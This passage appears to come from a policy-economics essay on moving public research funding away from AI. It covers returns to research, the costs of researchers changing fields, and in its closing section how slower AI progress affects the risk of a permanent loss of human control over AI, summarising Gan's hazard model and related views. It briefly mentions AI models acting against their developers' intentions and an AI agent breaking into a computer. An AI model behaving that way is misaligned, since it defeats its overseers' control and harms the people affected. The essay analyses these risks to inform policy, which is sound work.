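These estimates are less precise than they look. Most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, and when Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, the 95% interval for the yearly return runs from 62% to 401%. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return at 150% to 300%. The study also doesn't estimate returns for individual agencies or fields, so it can't be used to compare a dollar spent at the NIH with one spent at the NSF.

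### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from who pays for the research. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) compares its 171% yearly return with 67% for all American research (Jones and Summers's $13.3 expressed as a rate) and an estimated 55% for private research. Government has paid for about 46% of American research since 1947, so if private research returns 55% and all research returns 67%, government research has to return about 81%.

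That average includes defence. If civilian government research returns 171%, defence research would have to return about 10% to produce that average. This is believable, since defence agencies keep many results secret and spend most of the money developing weapons. But if civilian research returned 210%, defence research would have to return minus 22%, which Fieldhouse and Mertens themselves doubt. The top of their range is therefore probably too high, unless one of the other estimates is wrong.

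Civilian public research may return more than private research because 34% of federal research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research spending. Companies have little reason to pay for knowledge that their rivals will use.

These estimates give no reason for the NSF to move its AI grants to biology, since both are civilian public research. A levy on company AI research that paid for public science, however, would move money from a category with a return of about 55% to one with a return of about 171%. The gain would be large if AI companies resembled the average private firm, but nobody knows whether they do.

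### Clancy's seventyfold return

Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, though later in the same report he prefers a figure of around 60.

Clancy assumes that a dollar does more good for a poorer person, in inverse proportion to income, so his estimate doesn't mean that science returns $70 per dollar. Average world income was about $16,550 per person in 2019, so a dollar given to someone with that income would already score about 3. He also counts benefits to the whole world and the value of longer lives, and the longer lives make up a little under half of the total.

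Clancy's figure depends heavily on how he models population growth. His simpler model gives a return of 331, because small gains in survival keep adding people forever. His preferred model follows forecasts in which the world's population stops growing. Both models assume that a year without science would cut that year's technological growth from 1% to 0.75%, and that the effect would take 74 years to reach the average person. Clancy explains how he chose these numbers, but they are partly guesses.

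A value of b between about $4 and $10 per dollar of civilian public research fits the American evidence. Someone who counts health benefits in full, or includes benefits abroad, could defend a higher value.

### Why a high average doesn't settle the question

A high b is a good argument for spending more on research, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to move money from one kind of research to another. Clancy similarly notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that economy-wide averages cannot show whether government research does better or worse than other research.

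AI makes the problem worse because part of its value consists of help to other fields. Let h be the value of a dollar of AI research outside science. Then

a = h + sb

If nobody replaces the cut and moving the money costs nothing, the shift gains value when b is greater than h + sb. If s is 0.5, for example, b has to be more than twice h. If s is 1 or more and h is positive, the shift can't gain value however large b is. If other funders make up a third of the cut, that limit on s rises from 1 to 1.5. The earlier range for s, from 0.3 to 2, includes values on both sides of the limit in either case.

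All of these quantities should be marginal. Jones and Summers estimate that the next dollar of American research returns between $3.7 and $11.4, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and whether past discoveries make new ones easier. The $3.7 comes from a case in which doubling research effort produces only 17% more innovation, but each discovery makes later ones much easier, which keeps the return fairly high.

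They also argue that marginal and average returns may be close because funders are bad at predicting success. At one venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted which would do well. If grant reviewers do no better, the next proposal in line is about as good as the last one funded. This argument is persuasive for two proposals in the same field but less so for whole fields, because a budget office can easily see which field has just received much more money and which has had to switch off working equipment.

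### Competition and fashionable fields

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) argues that competition draws too many researchers to the most rewarding problems. A team that joins a popular problem considers its own chance of success, but ignores that it lowers other teams' chances and that one of them might have solved the problem anyway.

In a simplified example, four teams choose between a fashionable problem worth 100 and a neglected one worth 40. Each team has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem it works on, and teams on the same problem share the expected reward equally. If all four choose the fashionable problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.75%, so each team expects about 23. A team that switched to the neglected problem would expect only 20, so no team has a reason to switch.

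But the fourth team raises the chance of solving the fashionable problem only from 87.5% to 93.75%, which adds 6.25 to the expected value. Moving that team to the quiet problem would add 20. The total would rise from 93.75 to 107.5, even though the fashionable problem is worth more than twice as much as the quiet one.

AI research seems likely to be crowded in this way, because several companies are building similar general-purpose models and each gains by being first. If crowding is severe, *a* is well below the average value of AI research, and a cut loses little. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster on a few problems, which fits this account, though their finding concerns the use of AI in natural science.

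The theory is a weaker argument for cutting grants to AI researchers whose work nobody else is doing, such as a professor who tests unusual ways of checking a model's reasoning. Hopenhayn and Squintani's main argument also leaves out what AI does for other fields, and a crowded field can still deserve a large budget if everyone else depends on it.

### The fields that others build on

Liu and Ma, in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), take up this dependence between fields. They use patent citations to estimate how much each field draws on the others, and derive the division of research money that makes people best off over time. The best share for field i is

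γᵢ = (1 − δ)βᵢ + δ(γ₁ω₁ᵢ + γ₂ω₂ᵢ + …)

Here βᵢ is the share of people's spending that goes to products from field i, and ω₁ᵢ is the share of field 1's citations that go to field i. δ lies between zero and one, and is higher when society is more patient or puts new knowledge to use faster. In words, a field deserves money partly for the products people buy from it and partly for what people in other fields learn from it. A citation counts for more when it comes from a field that deserves a large budget. Each field's share of the budget therefore depends on the other fields' shares, so they have to be solved together.

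The table gives an invented example in which δ is 0.8. Basic science here means subjects such as mathematics, physics and psychology, whose results aren't sold directly.

| Field | Share of people's spending | Citations to AI | Citations to medicine | Citations to basic science | Best share of research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 24% |
| Medicine | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
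| Basic science | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 49% |

Basic science should get about half the money, even though it has no customers. A less patient society, with δ at 0.5, would give basic science only 22% and medicine 50%, while AI's share would rise slightly to 28%.

In this model, the value of the next dollar in a field is proportional to the field's best share divided by its actual share. Suppose AI and medicine each receive 40% of the money and basic science 20%. The next dollar is then worth 0.59 in AI, 0.67 in medicine and 2.47 in basic science. Moving a dollar from AI to medicine would raise its value by about 13%, while moving it to basic science would roughly quadruple it.

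Suppose other fields depend more on AI: 40% of medicine's citations go to AI and none to basic science, while 30% of basic science's citations go to AI and 70% to itself. AI's best share rises to 38%, and its next dollar is worth 0.96. Moving that dollar to medicine loses about 30% of its value. Moving it to basic science still multiplies its value, but by 1.8 instead of four. Which field receives the money can therefore matter as much as whether to take it from AI.

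Nobody appears to have estimated either theory's result for AI. Liu and Ma use broad technology classes, which don't separate AI from the rest of computing. A new estimate would also need more than citation counts. The excess citations that Castro-Torres and colleagues found for AI papers would make AI look too central. Citation counts also miss AI's influence when scientists use AlphaFold without citing it or companies keep their methods secret, which would make AI look less central than it is.

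Liu and Ma also find that a country has less reason to fund central fields if it learns a lot from abroad. Britain can use AI models developed in America, so it may have less reason than the United States to pay for AI research that helps its other sciences. But the same argument applies to British physics, because physicists publish openly and British companies can learn from foreign papers.

### Health, energy, physics and social science

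No study compares these fields using the same method. Fieldhouse and Mertens review studies of individual agencies, and most of those studies measure spillovers by counting patents, so they can't be used to rank the fields by value per dollar.

Health research has the most evidence on what funding yields. NIH grants lead to more private patents in drugs and biotechnology, mostly through indirect links. Within 15 years, about 7% of grants are acknowledged in a patent and about 33% produce research that a patent cites, so counting only the grant holders' own patents would miss most of the effect.

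Health research also has benefits that productivity figures mostly leave out. Jones and Summers report that health takes about 30% of American research spending. When they try to include the value of longer lives, their estimate of the overall return rises from $13.3 to between $15.8 and $31.9. Estimates based on productivity therefore probably undervalue medical research more than any other kind. That makes health the best-supported destination for the money, though this doesn't account for whether a particular biology project adds to the danger of a pandemic.

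Energy research also benefits many people who didn't pay for it. Judging by patents, firms in an Energy Department programme for small businesses keep only 25% to 50% of the value their research creates. If such a firm only recovered its costs, society would gain $2 to $4 for each dollar spent. Firms that won a grant were about twice as likely to raise venture capital as firms that narrowly missed one. These results come from small companies close to a product and may not apply to a university laboratory studying new battery chemistry.

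Basic physics has famous successes but no good estimate of the return. Satellite navigation depends on general relativity, for example, but nobody can add up the cost of all the theories that led nowhere. The closest statistical evidence comes from a study of NASA's moon programme, which raised manufacturing output and employment in the places that won contracts but did not produce lasting gains in local productivity. The study can't detect benefits that spread across the country or came from university research, so it does not contradict the high return to civilian research that Fieldhouse and Mertens found.

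There is a good case for giving physics some extra money. Britain's neutron source is cutting its running hours, although the country has already paid for the building. Running it for longer would cost mainly electricity and staff time, so money spent restoring those hours could easily produce more knowledge than the same amount spent on an average physics grant. Money for a new collider would have to cover construction as well as running costs.

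Social science has lost the most support in the United States, and it may also offer cheap gains. Riddle reports in *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science* (2026) that the NSF's social science directorate had made only seven awards by 28 May, when it usually makes hundreds a year. One of her examples is earthquake warning, where getting people to sign up and respond is harder than predicting the shaking. But one example doesn't establish an average return, and some of the unfunded projects were probably weak.

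On this evidence, defence looks like the worst place to move the money. If weapons development brings no productivity benefits, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate implies a yearly return of about 24% for defence research, against 171% for civilian research. The main purpose of defence research is security, which productivity can't measure. But the 2027 request to cut basic AI research at the NSF while increasing applied AI at the defence and energy departments would be hard to justify on economic grounds.

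### AI's debt to other sciences

Some research funded in psychology or mathematics eventually contributes to AI. Reinforcement learning, for example, originated in B.F. Skinner's animal experiments. Psychology also contributed to artificial neural networks, which researchers began building in the 1950s in loose imitation of brain cells. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the best-known early networks, was a psychologist, as was David Rumelhart, who helped popularise the modern way of training them in 1986.

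Economics contributed too. In the Technology Policy Institute piece, Wallsten traces that training method to Paul Werbos, who was at Harvard using DARPA money to try to understand complex systems. Werbos later ran an NSF programme that supported work leading to today's AI. Wallsten also says that the transformer, the design behind current language models, draws on psychological research going back to the 19th century. That link is looser, because although psychologists studied attention long before computer scientists used the word, the engineers who built the transformer were mainly trying to improve translation software.

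These cases show that AI drew on other fields, but not how much later AI would have developed without their contributions. Several people independently worked out versions of the neural network training method, so AI might have developed only a few years later if Werbos had never received his funding.

A government that cuts psychology funding to pay for AI could slow AI later. Tom Griffiths, who studies cognition and AI at Princeton, told Riddle that the loss might go unnoticed for years before the country fell behind others. The delay would probably be long. Werbos described his method in 1974, but neural networks didn't clearly beat rival approaches to image recognition until 2012. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar of benefit that arrives after 38 years is worth about 16 cents today, so psychology's contribution to AI adds only modestly to b unless the eventual benefit is very large.

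AI may also draw less on other fields in future. AI companies now employ many of the people who might otherwise have made such discoveries at universities, and they can test ideas on far larger computers. But companies tend to look for improvements they can use soon, and no one in 1938 would have funded Skinner's animal experiments for their use in computing.

Any boost psychology grants give to AI will probably come too late to affect the systems that worry people now, but psychology could help with safety much sooner. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Riddle that almost all of AI's failures occur where people and AI systems meet, for example when users become attached to a chatbot or trust a false answer. That is too broad, because an AI agent can break into a computer without misleading any user. But when a failure does involve people, a psychologist may be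 able to help without first learning to build AI.

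## What it costs to move researchers and equipment between fields

The share of value lost in the move, k in the equation, depends on who gets the money. An agency that takes money from an AI laboratory can give it to malaria specialists whose proposals it turned down last year, and then nobody has to retrain. The loss comes from delays and from higher salaries if the agency hires in a hurry. If the AI researchers follow the money into malaria research, the bigger loss is likely to come from their inexperience. Both can happen at once, so

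k = mp + (1 − m)q

Here m is the share of the money that pays people who are new to the field, p is the share of value lost on them, and q is the share lost on everyone else.

### The pivot penalty

The best evidence on p comes from a 2025 study in *Nature*. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research*, compared 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents with their authors' earlier work. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal and did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. If uᵢ is the share of earlier references that went to journal i, and vᵢ is the share in the new paper, then

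pivot size = 1 − (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / √[(u₁² + u₂² + …)(v₁² + v₂² + …)]

A pivot of zero means that a researcher's new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as her earlier work, and a pivot of one means that it cites none of the journals she cited before. If 80% of her earlier references went to an AI journal and 20% to a biology journal, and her next paper reverses those proportions, her pivot size is 0.53. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

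A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for large pivots appears in nearly every field and in patents too, and it has grown over the past five decades. The growth may reflect specialisation, since each field has more for a newcomer to learn.

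COVID-19 was an unusual test because it drew scientists from many fields to one subject almost overnight. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. Some authors barely had to move from their earlier work, with pivots below 0.2, while others had pivots above 0.9. COVID papers were highly cited as a group, but they still had less impact the further their authors had moved.

The pandemic helps test whether pivots cause the penalty. In ordinary times, researchers may change topic because their work is going badly, and they would then have written weaker papers anyway. The pandemic gave successful scientists a reason to move as well. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when they studied retractions, which can push scientists who relied on a discredited paper toward other topics through no fault of their own. A causal effect therefore seems likely, but its exact size is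 less certain because scientists still chose how far to move after each shock.

### From citations to lost value

If a paper's value were proportional to its chance of being highly cited, papers from the largest pivots would be worth 56% less than the average paper. That probably overstates the loss for someone who moves permanently, because Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work. A researcher who has spent four years on malaria no longer counts as pivoting when she writes about malaria. If she loses 56% for three years and nothing for the next seven, her average loss over the decade is about 17%. But the study doesn't establish that researchers recover fully after three years.

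The study by Hill and colleagues also provides less evidence about moves between fields as far apart as AI and malaria. When they sorted references into 154 broad fields instead of some 40,000 journals, only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5. Most of the pivots behind the main result are moves between neighbouring topics.

Citations are an imperfect measure of social value. A chemist who tested face masks in 2020, for example, could have prevented many infections with a paper that few scientists cited. Newcomers may also get fewer citations because they are unknown in the field. And 5% of papers are always in the 5% most cited, whether science as a whole is doing well or badly, so this measure can't be used to estimate how much knowledge the world loses when researchers move.

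Reputation can't be the whole explanation, though, because patents from larger pivots also had a lower market value, which Hill and colleagues estimated from stock-price movements on the day each patent was granted. Investors presumably care less than academics about who is well known in a field. Even so, stock prices reflect gains to shareholders and leave out most of the spillovers that make research worth funding.

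AI itself appears to be a counterexample. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), which took off in 2012. Researchers who stuck with their old topics published more, but their work had less impact after 2012. Those who had been most successful before the change adapted more slowly.

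These researchers moved toward the fastest-growing part of their field, and much of what they knew about statistics and programming remained useful. Someone who leaves AI because a grant ended is moving away from a growing field. The study is therefore good evidence that AI researchers can retool within AI, for example from capability to safety research, but weak evidence that they would do well in ecology.

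### The price of a change of direction

Researchers also have to be willing to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to persuade them. He studied competitions in which the NIH reserved $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and looked at how much money each competition offered, how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. Scientists who pass up a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one on a familiar topic show how much they dislike changing direction.

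Scientists strongly dislike changing what they study. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article about the study, puts the price of a 30% change in a scientist's research at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant pays. This is an expected sum, so a scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning would want a $16 million grant. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Over a four-year grant that is also about $4 million, although the two estimates measure the change differently.

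Familiarity with the topic affected whether researchers applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. An agency that announces a large malaria programme should therefore expect applications mostly from people who already study malaria or something close to it. In the formula, m will usually be small unless the agency makes a special effort to raise it.

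The scientist spends the $4 million on research, which has value of its own, so only the part that makes up for retraining and lost time belongs in k and should be subtracted from the benefits of a shift. Myers found that the benefits of targeted grants may exceed their extra cost, because the grants attracted more productive scientists.

He also checked whether winners did the research the NIH wanted, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the target. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single round of grants would probably not move researchers out of AI for good.

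All of this concerns biomedical scientists choosing among biomedical topics. Moving an AI researcher could cost more, because the new field may be further from their own and companies offer well-paid jobs. It could cost less if the researcher's methods work on almost any kind of data.

### Students who change fields

People who haven't yet built a career in one field should find it easier to enter another. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. Of these applications, 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree.

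The university admitted applicants who were changing subject about 1.3 percentage points less often, partly because they had slightly lower grades. Among applicants with similar records, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

Students who changed subject had more trouble finishing the degree than getting in. At any given stage of the degree, they graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than comparable students who hadn't changed. This figure reflects both late finishes and dropouts, so it doesn't mean that 10.7% of them never graduated. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups published or how often other researchers cited them.

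The lack of a publication penalty is encouraging, but the university had turned away applicants it thought would struggle, so students who switch fields might generally do worse than the ones it admitted. The study also covers all subjects at one university, so it can't show how computer science students would do elsewhere. Still, a delay in graduating looks much less serious than the fall in impact that Hill and colleagues found among established researchers.

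### When money arrives faster than researchers

Hiring only people who already know the field keeps p out of the calculation, but it can raise q. Training a scientist takes years, so a field whose budget suddenly doubles can't hire twice as many scientists. Laboratories compete for the same people, which drives up salaries. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending had raised scientists' pay significantly, and argued that estimates which ignored this could overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%.

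Suppose a field spends all its money on salaries, and the number of researchers rises by η% for every 1% rise in pay. If the budget is multiplied by B, the number of researchers is multiplied by

B^(η / (1 + η))

When η, the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay, is 1, doubling the budget raises both pay and the number of researchers by 41%. When η is 0.5, pay rises by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%. Higher pay benefits the scientists, but a dollar of pay is worth about a dollar, far less than the estimated return on a dollar of public research.

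Salaries rise like this partly because people can't easily change fields. If AI researchers could move to biology without any loss, transferring money from AI to biology would also supply the extra workers, and biology would have little reason to raise pay. η should also grow over time, as better pay attracts more students.

Congress did something similar when it doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers whose pay depended on winning grants. Budget growth then slowed, and over the next decade inflation reduced the budget's purchasing power by about a fifth. The share of research project applications that the NIH funded fell from around 30% during the doubling to about 20% by 2006.

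The number of new grants can fall even when the budget doesn't. Suppose an agency gives four-year grants that each cost one unit a year. With a steady budget of 100 units, it can start 25 grants a year. Its budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, which doubles it, and stays flat afterwards. The agency can start 66 grants in the fifth year of growth but only 42 the following year, because most of its money is already committed to earlier grants. This 36% drop comes just as the students and postdocs who joined during the boom start applying for their own grants.

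Some of these people leave research, so the money spent on training them produces less than planned. The damage can outlast the boom that caused it. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's outside grants from 2015, discusses how the agency went from funding 60% of applications to 10%, and how "soft money" (salaries paid from grants) affects researchers. That decline took much longer than the doubling and its aftermath, so they can explain only part of it.

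Other fields could probably absorb the NSF's AI grants without difficulty if the money were spread among many of them. The grants total only slightly more than the NSF's older directorates lost between 2024 and 2026, so many laboratories should have room for as many staff as they recently had. Money from the 3% levy on AI companies described earlier would be harder to absorb because it could double the NSF's budget at once.

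### Where AI researchers could go

Researchers can move most easily when they can apply a method they already know to a new problem. A researcher who trains programs to recognise objects in photographs could work on microscope images or telescope surveys, and someone who studies the mathematics of learning could move into statistics. Many of the medical AI researchers whom the NIH funds already know a disease and its data, so they could take up ordinary medical statistics without starting again. But few AI researchers could run a clinical trial or grow protein crystals without years of training.

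The moves that waste the least expertise also tend to keep researchers closest to AI. A computer vision researcher who starts classifying galaxies, for example, is still doing AI research, at least by the definition used to count NIH projects. That is fine for someone who wants to slow general-purpose models and keep scientific tools, but it achieves little for someone who wants less AI and more telescopes.

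High pay at AI companies makes it harder to move their researchers to other fields. Suppose a university laboratory offers $100,000 a year and an AI company offers $500,000. A $1 million grant would employ ten people for a year at the first salary and two at the second. If the receiving field matches company pay, it may have to raise its other salaries too. If it doesn't, it will mostly get people who dislike company work, care a lot about the new subject or have no company offer. The first two groups could be excellent, but the engineers who know how to train the largest models would be the hardest to attract, and a slowdown would most need to move them.

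Pay is less of a problem for doctoral students, who haven't yet turned down a high salary. But a student who trains in biology and learns machine learning can still join an AI company later.

### Whether AI computers suit other sciences

AI chips are best at multiplying large tables of numbers with only a few digits of precision. Scientists can use them directly for image analysis, protein prediction and many molecular simulations. Other work, including much of fluid dynamics and quantum chemistry, needs 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits so that small errors don't build up over millions of steps.

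Chip makers have been giving up speed in 64-bit arithmetic to make room for faster AI calculations. According to Nvidia's published figures, its B300 chip does 64-bit arithmetic at roughly a thirtieth of the speed of the B200, which is from the same generation. A newer AI computer can therefore be less useful to a climate scientist than an older one. Software can recover some of the lost speed by combining many imprecise calculations into a precise result, but scientists may have to rewrite programs that took decades to develop.

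The loss on equipment is probably small for public grants, which pay mostly for people. Companies own most of the largest AI computers, and a levy on those companies would raise money without transferring their chips. The receiving field may also have to wait for its own equipment. A new telescope, for example, can take a decade to build. At a discount rate of 5%, even a two-year wait reduces the value of the research by about 9%.

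### A range for k

The table puts these pieces together for three kinds of transfer. The inputs are judgements, and the evidence would allow others.

| Transfer | Share paid to newcomers (m) | Loss on newcomers (p) | Loss on everyone else (q) | Total loss (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring the staff of recently cut laboratories | 0 | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Funding a field's best rejected proposals, with a few AI researchers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
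| Doubling a field's budget in five years, with many AI researchers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

If a dollar in the receiving field is normally worth $7, it would be worth about $6.10 in the second case and $3.30 in the third. The cost of moving is therefore a weak objection to a modest transfer but a serious one to a large, hurried one. The first row holds only for a short time. For example, restoring the lost running hours at Britain's neutron source will no longer be cheap once its specialists have found other jobs.

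### Lowering the cost

Spreading a transfer over more years helps with both salaries and stop-start damage. If the agency in the earlier example doubled its budget by growing 7% a year for ten years, new grants would fall by 21% instead of 36% when growth stopped. It could soften the fall further by tapering the growth or saving some of the money for later years. But a gradual transfer also leaves money in AI for longer, which matters to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon.

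Scientists seem to prefer gradual change too. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) compared the research topics of 2,094 high-energy physicists in 2000–2009 with their topics in 2015–2019, when particle colliders were producing fewer surprises and astrophysics was offering new ones. The physicists mostly moved to areas where they could reuse what they knew. But the study included only people who kept publishing in the field, so it doesn't cover those who failed to adapt and left.

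Agencies could pay for the retraining itself, though Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without permanent jobs. A five-year retraining grant might therefore be enough for a professor, while a postdoc would also need some prospect of a job afterwards.

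Redirecting students should cost less than redirecting professors. A government could move doctoral scholarships from AI to other subjects and let current AI students finish, but the receiving fields would have to wait several years for the new students to complete their degrees. Xiang and colleagues found that a recommendation from someone in the new field may remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty for changing fields, though on their main measure this could be due to chance. Summer placements in the new field would be a cheap way for students to earn such a recommendation.

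Mixed teams are the obvious way to use established AI researchers sooner, since a colleague who knows the field can spot a useless question or a bad dataset. In Gautheron's study, physicists with more varied collaborators changed direction more, and collaborators mattered most for long moves. That doesn't show that the resulting work was better, and Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty for teams as well as individuals. It would be safer to fund an established malaria laboratory to hire one AI researcher than to pay an AI laboratory to take up malaria.

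## How slower AI research changes catastrophic risk

A smaller AI budget lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it slows capability research, safety researchers and governments use the extra time to find ways to make AI less dangerous, and AI companies then adopt them. If any of these steps fails, the fall in the probability of catastrophe, d, is close to zero. It can also be negative, because delay has its own dangers.

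### Where the chain can break

Cutting public grants barely slows capability research, since ending all the NSF's AI grants would delay a year's progress by only a few days.

A longer delay helps only if people work on safety in the meantime. A cut that ends safety grants along with capability grants leaves fewer safety researchers to use the extra time. Some safety work can't start early, because a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

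Governments need far more time to pass AI laws than a budget cut could give them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but SB 53, California's fairly light transparency law for AI developers, passed only in September 2025. In Gan's scenario, halving a leading company's capability research delays the most advanced systems by about four months, roughly an eighth of the time between those two dates. Legislators might finish a bill in four months if they were already debating it, but they would barely have time to start a new one.

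Companies may also ignore what safety researchers learn. A company has a strong reason to skip a three-month safety test if a competitor is two months behind.

### Risk per month and risk per step

*State risk* builds up for as long as AI stays at a given level of capability. The longer people use a powerful model, the more chances there are for someone to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions. *Step risk* comes from each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. Slowing down adds to state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless the extra time produces safety knowledge that lowers both.

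Suppose AI takes ten months to pass through a dangerous range of capability, with a state risk of 1% a month and a step risk of 10% for the whole range. The total risk is about 19%. If AI takes 20 months instead, the total rises to 26%. But if the slower pace also lets safety researchers halve both kinds of risk, the total falls to 14%.

Nobody has measured how much of AI's danger is state risk and how much is step risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, and dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids as state risks. Gan assumes that AI's danger is half state risk and half step risk.

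### Gan's model

Gan follows one company through the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. The company has a growing stock of computing, K. It gives a share x to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers. Capability, F, runs from zero at the start to one at the end, and advances at

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is how productive researchers are when they use a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. The elasticity ε is one half, as before.

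The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state risk at that level of capability, k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and S is safety knowledge. Each rise of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

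At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the computing, safety 5% and customers 45%. Gan assumes that this leads to catastrophe 75% of the time, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Safety researchers learn enough to halve the danger about every eight months. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing, because the company can learn by watching models already in use. Additional computing brings diminishing returns for the other half, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

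Gan then asks how much the company could reduce the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the value of its services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This would allow a constant safety share of 14.8% without delaying capability research, and would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, would lower it to 51%. Early work helps more because the knowledge protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from it, because the models they give up are weaker.

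If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same early safety work lowers it to 14%. These percentages follow from the risks Gan assumed and are not forecasts.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking computing from customers costs them services straight away but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research leaves current services alone, but customers have to wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the computing that capability research will no longer need once it reaches the endpoint. Gan compares how much each source reduces the hazard per unit of service that customers lose. In the baseline, capability research is the cheaper source of safety money when

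√(j / i) − 1 < 0.34

where i is the customers' share before the endpoint, 35.2% in this case, and j is their share afterwards. The left side is the jump in the value of their services when capability research finishes. The condition holds when j is below 63.5%. If customers can immediately use all the computing that capability research releases, j is 95%, the jump is 64%, and customers are the cheaper source. If they can use none of it, j stays at 45%, the jump is only 13%, and capability research should pay too.

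The answer depends on how much of the computing capability research uses at the start and how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. Gan chose that rate instead of estimating it. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing, taking computing from it loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. This suggests that the computing should come from capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

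A company that gives up more for safety eventually has to slow capability research as well. In the baseline, once customers have given up about 30% of their services, taking the next unit of computing from capability research is a smaller sacrifice than taking it from services, even if customers could later use all the released computing. Taking more from services also brings diminishing reductions in risk. If customers gave up 69% of their services and capability research kept its full share of computing, the risk would still be 30%.

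### What the results depend on

The speed of safety learning matters most, and Gan bases it on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

When productivity is low enough, slowing capability research increases the danger. With the larger safety share, the threshold is 16.3% of the baseline, at which safety knowledge halves the danger about every three years. So slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely if safety researchers learn more slowly than that and half of AI's danger is state risk.

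McAleese's guess implies much slower learning. He put the risk from superintelligence at about 50% if someone had built it in 2022, and guessed that each year of safety research would lower it by one percentage point, so halving the risk would take 25 years. He still favours delay over speed if the only other dangers are state risks such as war and asteroids, because he treats the danger from AI as a step risk. A year at the start of Gan's period lowers the risk by 35 points, compared with one point for McAleese. Some of this gap may be real, since safety researchers probably learn more per year when they have nearly dangerous systems to study, but most of it reflects how little anyone knows about how fast safety research lowers the risk.

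Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps keep its successors under control. In a version of the model where the danger continues and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a constant share of extra safety leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

### When standing still is dangerous too

Some economists argue that faster technological progress makes humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a world in which the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing while that risk is above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity can survive in the long run only if technology eventually becomes very safe, and faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level before then.

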